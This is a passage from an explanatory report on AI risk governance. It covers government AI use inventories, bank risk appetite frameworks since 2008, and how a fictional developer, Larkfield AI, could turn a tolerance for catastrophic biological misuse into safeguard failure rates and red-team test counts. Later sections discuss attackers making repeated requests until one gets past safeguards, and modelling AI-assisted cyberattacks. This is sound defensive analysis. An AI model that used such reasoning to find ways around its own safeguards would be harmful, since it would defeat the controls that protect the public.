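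These totals are a poor guide to how much AI use has grown. GovExec reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The two outlets probably started from different versions of the 2024 count. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, mainly because it began to include research and development projects.

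Auditors at GAO examined 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 financial year and found that five gave comprehensive information about every use they listed, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. The SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. Its officials told GAO they could not determine why it had not published earlier ones, because records were lacking and the staff responsible had changed.

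GAO's audit of the IRS is the most detailed. The agency's internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development. Some uses also took years to appear in the inventory. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not add it until June 2025.

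Missing entries are more serious than incomplete ones because readers won't know to ask about them. Besides ID.me's technology, auditors found that the IRS had left out several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather online information about suspects. Those responsible knew that the IRS had rules for AI but not that the rules applied to contractors' tools. Some investigators also worried about revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. For sensitive uses, GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a more detailed one in a separate list.

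GAO found these omissions by reading documents and interviewing officials, so there may well be others. As of May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts to see which involved AI. Public inventories are even shorter, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. In December 2024, the public inventory included 49 IRS uses, while the internal one included 107.

### AI that arrives without a purchase or a project

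Most inventories rely on a manager reporting a new project or a purchasing team noticing a new contract. Unapproved use by staff, often called shadow AI, involves neither. A Westmere caseworker might paste a claimant's medical letter into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. The council would have no contract or invoice to find, and the caseworker, the only person who could report the use, would have to admit to breaking the rules.

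Providing an approved tool probably reduces the temptation. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of major federal agencies had given at least one leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. But approving a tool doesn't determine how people use it. OMB lets agencies report document drafting as a single collective entry. If a caseworker used the same chatbot to decide on the reasons for refusing a claim, that would be a high-impact use. The agency would have to report it individually, which it could do only if someone noticed the change.

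Suppliers can also add AI to software that an organisation already owns. A routine update might give Westmere's payroll program a feature that flags suspicious sick leave, with no new purchase to trigger a check. OMB tells agencies to include in their inventories AI embedded in other software and AI that third parties supply. In Singapore, financial institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when someone else develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). To meet duties like these, an organisation could require suppliers to give notice before switching on new AI features.

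AI agents are harder to count because some exist for only a few hours. Suppose Westmere's software creates 500 agents a day, at an even rate, and each shuts down after two hours. About 42 would be running at any moment, but the council would create 182,500 in a year. An annual count would miss almost all of them, and a separate form for each would be impractical. It would make more sense to write one entry for each type of agent, stating its purpose and what it may do, and have the software log each copy automatically.

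Financial supervisors have only begun to address this. MAS plans to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). It also intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

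### Are inventories worth the effort?

Inventories take a lot of work and go out of date quickly. IRS reviewers had to meet the people behind each AI use to understand it properly, so the agency suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. At 11 agencies in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. If an organisation's AI uses double every year and it updates its inventory annually, the inventory will cover at most about half of current uses just before each update.

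Organisations can reduce the work of keeping an inventory by recording minor uses in less detail. OMB accepts that it is "impracticable" to report every use of common commercial software separately, so agencies can report 20 routine kinds of use collectively, such as transcribing meetings and sorting email. Organisations can also register AI when they buy it, by asking suppliers about it before they sign a contract. OMB has directed agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate.

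Software can find some of the AI use that people fail to report by searching network traffic for connections to AI services or searching contracts for relevant terms. IRS purchasing officials doubted that contract searches would work well, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology, but an official who had tested the method thought it was feasible. The IRS already had contract software with an AI feature for searching full documents, and had listed it in its AI inventory. However, GAO found that purchasing officials had no plans in May 2025 to review existing contracts for AI.

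These searches find tools more easily than uses. Westmere's network records would show that the benefits office had connected to the language model, but probably not whether a caseworker had asked it to tidy up a letter or to recommend a refusal, so someone still has to describe the use. IRS officials told GAO that they would rather receive a partial entry than none, even if it gave only a name, a contact and a business unit. This is a reasonable first step, but nobody can assign a risk tier until the entry also covers what the AI does and whom it affects.

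## How did bank and insurance supervisors make risk appetite binding after 2008?

Since the financial crisis of 2008, when some of the biggest banks failed and governments rescued many others, large banks have had to write down how much risk they will accept and defend that decision to supervisors. Most companies can make the same decision in private.

### What supervisors found after the crisis

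Early in 2009, twenty large financial firms rated their own risk management at the request of supervisors from seven countries. All twenty considered themselves fully in line with recommended practice on governance roles and policies. The supervisors thought the ratings were too positive overall. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (Senior Supervisors Group, 2009), they reported little evidence that boards helped to set their firm's risk appetite or knew how the firm's current risks compared with it. Several firms admitted that the risks they took differed from those their boards thought they were taking. Few boards were willing to combine their separate limits into an overall appetite, and firms' risk appetite statements often left out what managers would do after a breach.

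The same group interviewed directors and executives at fourteen firms for *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). Most had a risk appetite statement, but more than half of the firms said theirs had been in effect for a year or less. Some firms could show that their risk appetite had changed a decision. One had left a profitable business because its board and managers did not understand the risk, and that business later caused large losses at other firms. At another, traders breached a limit at the height of the crisis and asked the board to raise it. The risk committee refused, and its chair spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the traders were back within the limit.

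These are the firms' own accounts, and firms with less developed frameworks often had no such examples. Many also lacked the data to tell whether they were within their limits. Some needed days or weeks to add up their exposures, so they could breach a limit without knowing it at the time.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies, looked at the problem again in its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (February 2013). Nearly half of the surveyed firms failed to meet all the criteria for their risk management function. Very few could give clear examples of using their risk appetite framework in strategic decisions, according to The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013). Supervisors were partly responsible, because they did not agree on what the terms meant or how to judge a framework. The FSB therefore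 called for common definitions and guidance.

### What the 2013 principles require

The Financial Stability Board published its principles on risk appetite in November 2013. A bank following them starts with its risk capacity, sets its risk appetite below that, and divides the appetite into limits for its businesses and types of risk. It then compares the appetite and limits with its risk profile, which in bank supervision means its actual exposures at a given moment.

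The written statement has to cover the bank's material risks in both normal and stressed conditions. A bank that sets its appetite only for an ordinary year could stay within that appetite every year and still fail in a recession. The statement also has to include figures that staff can divide among business lines and add up again, and describe risks that are harder to measure, such as misconduct and reputational damage.

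The principles divide the work among several people. The table gives their main duties.

| Role | Setting the appetite | Responding to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the framework and checks that business plans fit the appetite | Questions managers and makes sure they act |
| Chief executive | Proposes an appetite with the risk and finance chiefs and turns it into limits | Acts to reduce the risk and has a policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches |
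| Chief risk officer | Develops the appetite, agrees the limits and monitors them independently | Promptly tells the board and chief executive about any material breach that could take the bank outside its appetite |
| Business line leaders | Build the limits into plans, pay decisions and daily work | Reduce the risk and promptly tell the chief risk officer |

Internal auditors, or another independent assessor, check whether the risk appetite framework works. The Financial Stability Board also wants supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors approved managers' proposals without challenging them. It observes that boards that approve the risk appetite statement tend to understand it better than boards that only "receive" or "note" it.

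### How one bank turns its capacity into limits

Calder Bank, a fictional lender, has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count more. It has $14 billion of capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses. Regulators require it to keep at least $10.5 billion.

| Step | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | $3.5 billion of loss | $14 billion of capital minus the required $10.5 billion |
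| Appetite | $2 billion of loss in a severe stress | The board wants $1.5 billion to spare |
| Limit for credit risk | $1.2 billion | Borrowers fail to repay |
| Limit for market risk | $0.4 billion | Prices move against the bank's investments |
| Limit for operational risk | $0.3 billion | Fraud, system failures, lawsuits and fines |
| Reserve | $0.1 billion | The chief executive can allocate it later |

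The "severe stress" is an imagined recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by 30%. If the bank lost the full $2 billion, it would have $12 billion of capital left, or 12% of its risk-weighted assets.

The $1.5 billion to spare may not be enough in a recession. Borrowers weaken and their loans may carry higher risk weights, so risk-weighted assets can rise even if the bank lends nothing new. If Calder's rose to $115 billion, the 10.5% requirement would be about $12.1 billion, and a loss that the board had agreed to accept would leave the bank below it. A stress test that included this effect would show that the board needed to choose a smaller appetite or raise more capital.

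A loan officer can't easily apply a $1.2 billion limit on losses in a hypothetical recession, so Calder converts it into limits on lending. It gives the commercial property team $0.4 billion of the credit limit. In its stress test, these loans lose 8% of their value, so the team may lend up to $5 billion ($0.4 billion ÷ 0.08). The loan officer can then check whether another $50 million loan would keep the team within that limit.

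Suppose offices then start to empty and the bank raises its estimate of the stress loss from 8% to 11%. The team's $5 billion of loans would now lose $0.55 billion, which is $0.15 billion over its limit, even though it has made no new loans. Calder could sell about $1.4 billion of the loans to get back under the limit. Or it could raise the team's limit by giving it the $0.1 billion reserve and $0.05 billion of the market risk limit, if the traders can do without it. The total would still be $2 billion, and the Financial Stability Board permits such transfers within the overall appetite if senior managers and, where appropriate, the board approve them.

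Calder's board could instead raise the appetite to $2.15 billion, which is still well below capacity. That may be sensible if circumstances have changed, but a board that did it after every breach would effectively have no limit. The Senior Supervisors Group accepted that appetites must sometimes change, and wanted firms to document each change so that it would be a deliberate decision rather than drift.

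### What the industry asked for

Banks broadly supported the principles but wanted more freedom in applying them. Portilla (2013) made their case for the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, in *IIF Response to FSB's Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework*. One objection was that the draft seemed to assume a bank could divide its risk appetite among its businesses as it would a budget, when the risks of individual businesses don't simply add up to the bank's total risk.

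Calder's limits can be added together because they are all losses in the same imagined recession. But banks also set limits using the loss that each business has only a small chance, say 1%, of exceeding. The same measure for the whole bank is usually smaller than the sum of these limits, because the worst year for lending may be an ordinary year for trading. If Calder's three limits were of this type, and the losses were independent and followed bell curves centred on zero, the figure for the whole bank would be √(1.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = $1.3 billion rather than $1.9 billion. Portilla also pointed out that two businesses may offset each other's risks, in which case raising one limit and cutting the other could increase the bank's total risk.

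The argument is correct, but it also suits a bank that wants higher limits. Risks that are independent in normal years tend to cause losses together in a crisis, when the true figure would be closer to $1.9 billion. In its final principles, the Financial Stability Board told banks to consider how risks interact and might compound one another, and acknowledged that dividing up the appetite takes judgement.

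The industry won several other changes. The final definition of capacity includes a bank's expertise and technology as well as its capital, so a bank with enough capital may still lack the capacity to trade something its staff don't understand. Banks can apply the framework to small subsidiaries in proportion to the subsidiaries' risk. The draft had boards "determine" what to do about breaches, which Portilla considered a job for managers. The final version instead has boards make sure appropriate action is taken.

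The Financial Stability Board kept separate lists of duties for the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer, despite a request to stop assigning duties to particular executives. It did let banks adapt the precise roles to their own structure. Keeping the lists seems reasonable, since executives can easily leave a duty to one another when it belongs to "senior management" in general.

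Firms still had trouble dividing their overall risk appetite among business lines. IACPM/PwC's *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014) surveyed 78 banks, insurers and development banks, and 68% named this as a challenge, more than named any other. About 60% rated their framework as leading or highly developed for the institution as a whole, but 60% rated it less than adequate in lower-level business lines, such as credit cards or car loans. These were self-assessments, and the 2009 exercise suggests that firms tend to rate themselves too highly, so the frameworks may have been worse than reported.

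### How much legal force do the rules have?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can't compel a bank to do anything, so it depends on national supervisors to enforce the principles. According to an FSB review from earlier in 2013, supervisors can respond to weak risk governance by trying persuasion, demanding extra capital, restricting some of the bank's activities, imposing fines or, as a last resort, withdrawing its licence. Some authorities had the power to fine but found it hard to use, because the process was cumbersome or they lacked the will.

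In the United States, the OCC, which supervises national banks, began pressing large banks informally in 2010 and in 2014 adopted written "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards, a bank should have a comprehensive written risk appetite statement that its board or a board committee reviews and approves. It should also set limits for the units that take risks and have a process for handling breaches, including when and how to inform the OCC.

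These standards are guidelines, but the OCC can enforce them because it issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. If a bank falls short, the agency can require a plan to fix the problem, and it can issue an enforceable order if the bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan or carry it out.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards to $700 billion, which would cut the banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The agency argued in the Federal Register (2025) that the standards are extremely prescriptive and that only the largest and most complex banks pose enough danger to justify the burden. It said smaller banks could design a framework to suit their own business, and their staff could spend more time on strategy. General safety and soundness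 standards would still apply to these banks, and the OCC could still impose the heightened standards on one with unusually complex or risky operations. The OCC's list of final rules did not include the change as of early September 2026.

In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*) and pay less attention to process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). This could stop examiners from criticising a bank over trivial paperwork, but it may also make it harder for them to object to a vague appetite statement before the bank has lost money.

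Insurers have a comparable duty, the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). The EU's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Many insurers calculate this with a standard formula, which may not suit their business. An insurer with most of its policies in one river valley, for example, could lose far more in a flood than the formula implies. In the ORSA, each insurer works out how much capital it needs given its own risks, strategy and board-approved risk limits, and assesses how far its risks depart from the formula's assumptions. The assessment does not set the legal minimum, but the supervisor sees the results and can demand more capital if the formula is badly wrong for that insurer. US states have similar requirements for large insurers, based on a 2012 model law.

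### Where the method works worst

Calder can control its credit risk by lending less, but it can't simply choose to have less fraud. Its $0.3 billion limit for operational risk is also much harder to check, because the bank has records of thousands of past loans but perhaps only one or two very large fines or lawsuits, and the next one may have a different cause.

For risks like these, the Financial Stability Board accepts qualitative assessments as long as the bank can still tell whether it is within its limits. The Senior Supervisors Group found firms tracking their reputation through news headlines and outside surveys, and about a third had a committee for it. US supervisors have since moved away from reputation risk, and the OCC's final rules for 2026 include one that prohibits regulators from using it. A US bank may still set itself a limit on reputation risk, but its supervisor is unlikely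 to enforce it.

Australia provides the clearest evidence of what can go wrong. Since 2015, the law has required its banks to maintain a risk appetite statement approved by the board. In 2017, the country's financial crime agency sued Commonwealth Bank, one of the largest, for breaking anti-money-laundering law. Among other failures, the bank had reported more than 53,000 large cash deposits at its machines late. It agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty.

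The *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), written by a panel appointed by the banking regulator, concluded that the bank's system for managing operational risk had worked better on paper than in practice. The panel thought that years of financial success had made the bank less attentive to non-financial risks. The regulator responded by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement.

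The same weakness appeared at other firms. *Director and Officer Oversight of Non-Financial Risk* (2019), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, covered seven large financial companies, including Commonwealth Bank. Managers had too often operated outside the appetite their boards had approved, particularly for compliance risk, and sometimes for long periods. The commission said boards needed to hold managers to the approved limits. These companies were not a representative sample, since all were in one country and were reviewed after a series of scandals, but they had formal risk appetite statements and experienced directors.

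An example from Calder suggests why a firm might tolerate such a breach. A bank's board decides that staff should file no more than 2% of reports on suspicious payments late, but they file 6% late. A trader who exceeds a limit can often get back under it by selling something the same afternoon, but the reporting team may need a new computer system that takes two years to build. Meanwhile the bank loses no money, and directors get used to seeing the same red mark in each quarterly report.

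The bank's capital also gives little reason to hurry. Commonwealth Bank's penalty was less than a tenth of its annual profit, so the failure would have seemed affordable under a limit based only on the bank's losses. Such a limit leaves out the harm that money laundering does to people outside the bank.

Calder's board could decide in advance what will happen if the bank stays outside its risk appetite. For example, if more than 2% of reports are late for three months in a row, the bank could stop opening the types of account that generate most of the reports, and executives could lose part of their bonuses. The bank would then have a financial reason to replace the computer system. It would also turn away some honest customers, so the board would have to be confident that 2% is the right limit before attaching such a penalty.

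### Is risk appetite a flawed idea?

Some practitioners think the concept itself is the problem. Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive, calls risk appetite "a flawed concept" and argues that nobody can define in advance every risk people might take while running a business. The risks keep changing, and so does the amount the business should accept. Calder's $5 billion property limit, for example, was right when the bank set it but too high once offices began to empty.

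The word "appetite" is also awkward for some risks. Portilla noted that many institutions preferred "tolerance" for operational and reputational risks, because "appetite" could give the wrong impression. A bank wants to lend and accepts some bad loans as a result, but it wants no fraud. If its board therefore declares "zero appetite" for fraud, the bank will be in breach every day, and staff may learn not to take the statement literally.

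Supervisors never expected a risk appetite statement to cover every decision. The Financial Stability Board wants the framework to adapt as business and market conditions change, and to give directors and risk managers a basis for challenging executives' proposals. A fixed limit can help them do this even when it is slightly wrong. The committee that refused to raise its traders' limit in the crisis could do so without knowing the ideal figure, because the firm had chosen the limit before it was under pressure.

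Marks recommends working with the idea of risk appetite despite its flaws, partly because regulators require it. Marks proposes testing whether the people who take risks, at every level, have up-to-date guidance on what the board would accept. That guidance could come from a risk appetite statement or from the "risk criteria" in ISO 31000. The test would also identify managers who are too cautious, such as a Calder loan officer who turns away sound borrowers while the property team has $1 billion of its limit unused.

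## How can a limit on catastrophic AI harm be turned into operating limits?

Calder Bank based its limits on its own capital, but Larkfield AI can't do the same for biological misuse, because most of the harm would fall on the public. Larkfield would also earn more under a looser limit, while the public would bear most of the extra risk. It has to start from an amount of harm to the public and derive limits its engineers can test.

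### Who should set the limit?

A company can set a limit today, and it knows better than anyone what its model can do and how people use it. It also accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. They want companies to choose the limit before making the estimate.

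Even a company that did so would control only its own share of the total risk. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the public would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, or 1% over a decade.

A regulator could set a total limit for the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and governments also hold intelligence that developers lack, such as how many groups are trying to obtain biological weapons. The main difficulty is checking compliance, because the regulator would have to judge whether each company's risk estimates were sound and might need to make its own. California has not gone this far. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

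The third option is to ask the people who bear the risk. Jackson and colleagues mention one such effort, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. A campaign or consultation can probably establish which harms people refuse to accept, but it could not easily settle whether the limit should be a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. A national consultation would also leave out most possible victims, since an engineered pathogen could spread anywhere.

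These options can be combined. A regulator could consult the public and set the total limit, and companies could work out how to stay within their shares. Until then, a company that publishes its own limit at least gives outsiders a specific figure to dispute.

### Why a severity line is not a tolerance

Several frameworks and laws state how bad an event must be to count as severe or catastrophic. The table compares three of these lines.

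| Document | Deaths or injuries | Or damage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| xAI's risk management framework (2025) | More than 100 people dead | Over $1 billion | A "non-trivial" risk, with no figure |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | A "material" risk, with no figure |

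The lines are far apart. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would cross xAI's line and California's, but not OpenAI's.

None of the published severity lines is a risk tolerance, because none includes a probability. Suppose two companies with the same severity line both want to prevent any event that kills 1,000 people. One might accept a 1% chance of such an event each year, which is ten expected deaths a year, while the other accepts a one-in-a-million chance, which is one expected death every thousand years.

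Severity lines are still useful for setting scope. California's line determines which risks a developer's framework has to address, but not when the developer has reduced one of those risks enough.

Other official wording has the same gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes NIST's suggestion that a risk may be intolerable when "catastrophic risks are present". Taken literally, that would rule out any activity with any chance of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, comes closer. Its phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" covers both probability and severity, but the company gives no number for either.

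At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities instead of estimates of risk, and most did. Koessler and colleagues point out that leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since a dangerous capability does little harm if nobody who wants to misuse it can get access.

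### How US nuclear regulators set their limits

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem decades earlier, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts in its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For years the government licensed reactors on engineering judgement, without quantifying the remaining risk. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee urged the NRC to set numerical goals. The NRC began testing a first version in 1983 and adopted the final one in 1986.

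The goals start with limits on the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. For an average person within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these limits at about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

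A plant's engineers can't measure either risk directly, so the NRC uses limits on events inside the plant. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If it does, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives a limit of one serious release of radiation in 100,000 years. Engineers can study pumps, valves and concrete to see whether a design meets these limits.

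The intermediate limits were hard to set correctly. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years, but didn't define the term. Staff spent years on a definition and found that any version would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve. They gave up in 1993. Staff later worked back from the goal on prompt deaths to propose a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for large *early* releases, which occur before people nearby can evacuate. An AI company that sets its technical limits separately from its tolerance could also make them too strict, or could make them too loose, which is more dangerous.

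In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It used its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and plants still had to comply with those regulations.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for deliberate attacks. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Biological misuse of an AI model is also deliberate, and unlike a faulty pump, an attacker who fails to get past one safeguard will try another. The nuclear goals show how to divide a limit into parts, but they are little help in estimating how often people will attack.

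### From a tolerance to thresholds that staff can test

Campos and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI. A developer first sets its tolerance, then builds a risk model, which is a chain of steps like the one behind Larkfield's register entry. It uses the model to choose thresholds in pairs. Each pair has one threshold for a key risk indicator, usually a measure of what the AI model can do, and one for a key control indicator (KCI), a measure of how well a control works, such as the share of attacks that get past the safeguards.

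The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so choosing any two determines the third. In the researchers' fictional example, a developer wants to keep its chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. According to its risk model, an AI model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would push the risk above that tolerance unless the developer protected it against theft to a specified security level. The score is the KRI threshold and the security level is the KCI threshold. If the developer can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

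Both thresholds have to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one company whose framework named the biology tests it would run but not the score that would cause concern, so staff could run every test and still not know whether to act.

Koessler and colleagues also want developers to start with risk and derive capability thresholds from it, but they would apply the result less strictly. Tests of a model's capabilities are much more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause, so they recommend basing release decisions mainly on capability thresholds. A company could even keep a capability threshold that looked too loose given its risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but a company keen to release a model could use it as an excuse. As one safeguard, they suggest that the company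 notify the board or the regulator whenever estimated risk exceeds the limit, and perhaps give them a veto.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must explain the "acceptance criteria" they use to decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. For the main risks, including biological weapons, they must define measurable "risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the model and the safeguards, and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Because the tiers must refer to the model's capabilities but need not include estimates of risk, a company can follow the Code without stating what chance of disaster it accepts.

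### A worked limit for biological misuse

Larkfield's board decides to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its models enable an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It assigns 40% of this limit to biological misuse, 30% to cyberattacks and 20% to misalignment, and keeps 10% in reserve. It can safely add these shares because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The limit for biological misuse is therefore a 1 in 25,000 chance a year.

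The rough scenario behind Larkfield's register entry had ten people a year trying to make a weapon, most of them with little skill. For the limit, its analysts use two serious attempts a year by people with money, time and some laboratory experience. They estimate that each would have a 0.002 chance of causing mass deaths with the model's full help. (Strictly, this should be the increase over what the same people could achieve without the model.) The risk then depends on how often the safeguards fail to stop such a person:

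2 attempts × failure rate × 0.002 ≤ 0.00004

The failure rate can therefore be at most 0.00004 ÷ 0.004 = 0.01, or 1%. In the earlier scenario, one person in five would get past the safeguards. At that rate the risk would be 0.0008 a year, 20 times the share, so Larkfield would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access before releasing the model.

To show that the safeguards' failure rate is below 1%, Larkfield hires specialists to attack them. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of the safeguards blocking all *n* independent attacks would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 attacks. If the safeguards block all of 299 independent attacks, Larkfield can claim with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

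The table repeats the calculation for models that would give an attacker more or less help.

| Chance that an assisted attempt succeeds | Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 100% | None |
| 0.0002 | 10% | 29 |
| 0.002 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A model that gives an attacker only a 0.00002 chance of success would stay within the share even if the safeguards never worked. That is the natural level for Larkfield's capability threshold, because any more capable model needs safeguards. The company would still have to find a laboratory or knowledge test that shows when a model has reached that level.

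The table also shows how much the failure limit depends on the chance of success, which nobody knows well. If the analysts' estimate is ten times too low and the true chance is 0.02, the safeguards can be allowed to fail only 0.1% of the time, and Larkfield needs 2,995 clean tests to check that limit. With only 299, it would have checked a limit ten times too high.

Passing is harder than it may look from the table. Safeguards that fail 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests only about 5% of the time. Safeguards that fail 0.1% of the time would still have about a one in four chance of failing at least once. Larkfield could decide in advance to allow a single failure, but would then need 473 tests for the same confidence.

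What counts as an "attempt" also matters, because a determined attacker will make more than one request. If each request has a 1% chance of getting through and the attacker makes 50 independent requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. Each of the 299 tests therefore has to represent a whole campaign by a skilled attacker, which may take days or weeks, rather than another run of the same trick.

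Larkfield can also reduce the risk without improving the safeguards. If identity checks cut serious attempts from two a year to one every two years, the acceptable failure rate would rise from 1% to 4%.

### Is the limit strict enough?

Engineers could meet all of these limits and still expose the public to too much risk, because the limits depend on the board's figure of 1 in 10,000, which may be too high. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits in other industries for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British safety authority considered a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. A Swiss authority considered 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Limits for these activities don't transfer directly to AI, but Larkfield's figure is at the lenient end of the range.

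If the board chose 1 in a million instead, every figure derived from it would become 100 times stricter. Safeguards could fail only once in 10,000 attempts, and Larkfield would need 29,956 tests without a failure. No company is likely to pay experts to run that many realistic campaigns. Larkfield would have to show safety another way, for example by making the model much less useful to an attacker or by limiting its biology features to people it has checked.

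The 40% share may also be too large. The NRC's advisory committee supported a rule that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any safety objective. This would stop one poorly understood risk from using up most of the tolerance. Under that rule, Larkfield's failure rate would have to be below 0.25%, and showing this would take 1,197 tests without a failure. Campos and colleagues would instead let a developer give a larger share to the risks from its most valuable capabilities.

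British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for the annual risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle common in British safety regulation. Larkfield could adopt the same approach for its total risk. It would have to stop if the risk reached its current figure, and below that figure it would still have to pay for any reasonable improvement.

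### What happens when researchers estimate the numbers?

The best-developed attempt so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It first estimates these four factors without AI, using threat data and past cases, and then estimates how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given hacking exercise.

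Producing the estimates took a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one scenario in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five different experts and had a human expert check the results.

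The best AI available in late 2025 increased the modelled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities and disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently having overlooked that level. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

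Anterola and colleagues used a similar model to work backwards to a limit, as Larkfield did. They estimated that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards and access controls would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an openly available service would allow.

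That 1.5% rests largely on the researchers' assumptions. They also ignored AI's benefits to defenders, and borrowed the $1 billion benchmark from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. But some of their conclusions hold even if their estimates are far off. The estimated harm from public access exceeds the benchmark for any starting estimate of the global cost of cybercrime between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough depends on which figures they use.

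For biological weapons, the same team concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical limit. They did not estimate the number of attempts or the deaths that would follow. They also found that a simple chain of probabilities can understate the risk, because someone who wants a pathogen can often get it by several routes, such as ordering DNA or growing a sample from nature. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, a person who tries both has a 19% chance. An analyst who included only one route would nearly halve the estimate for that step.

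### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

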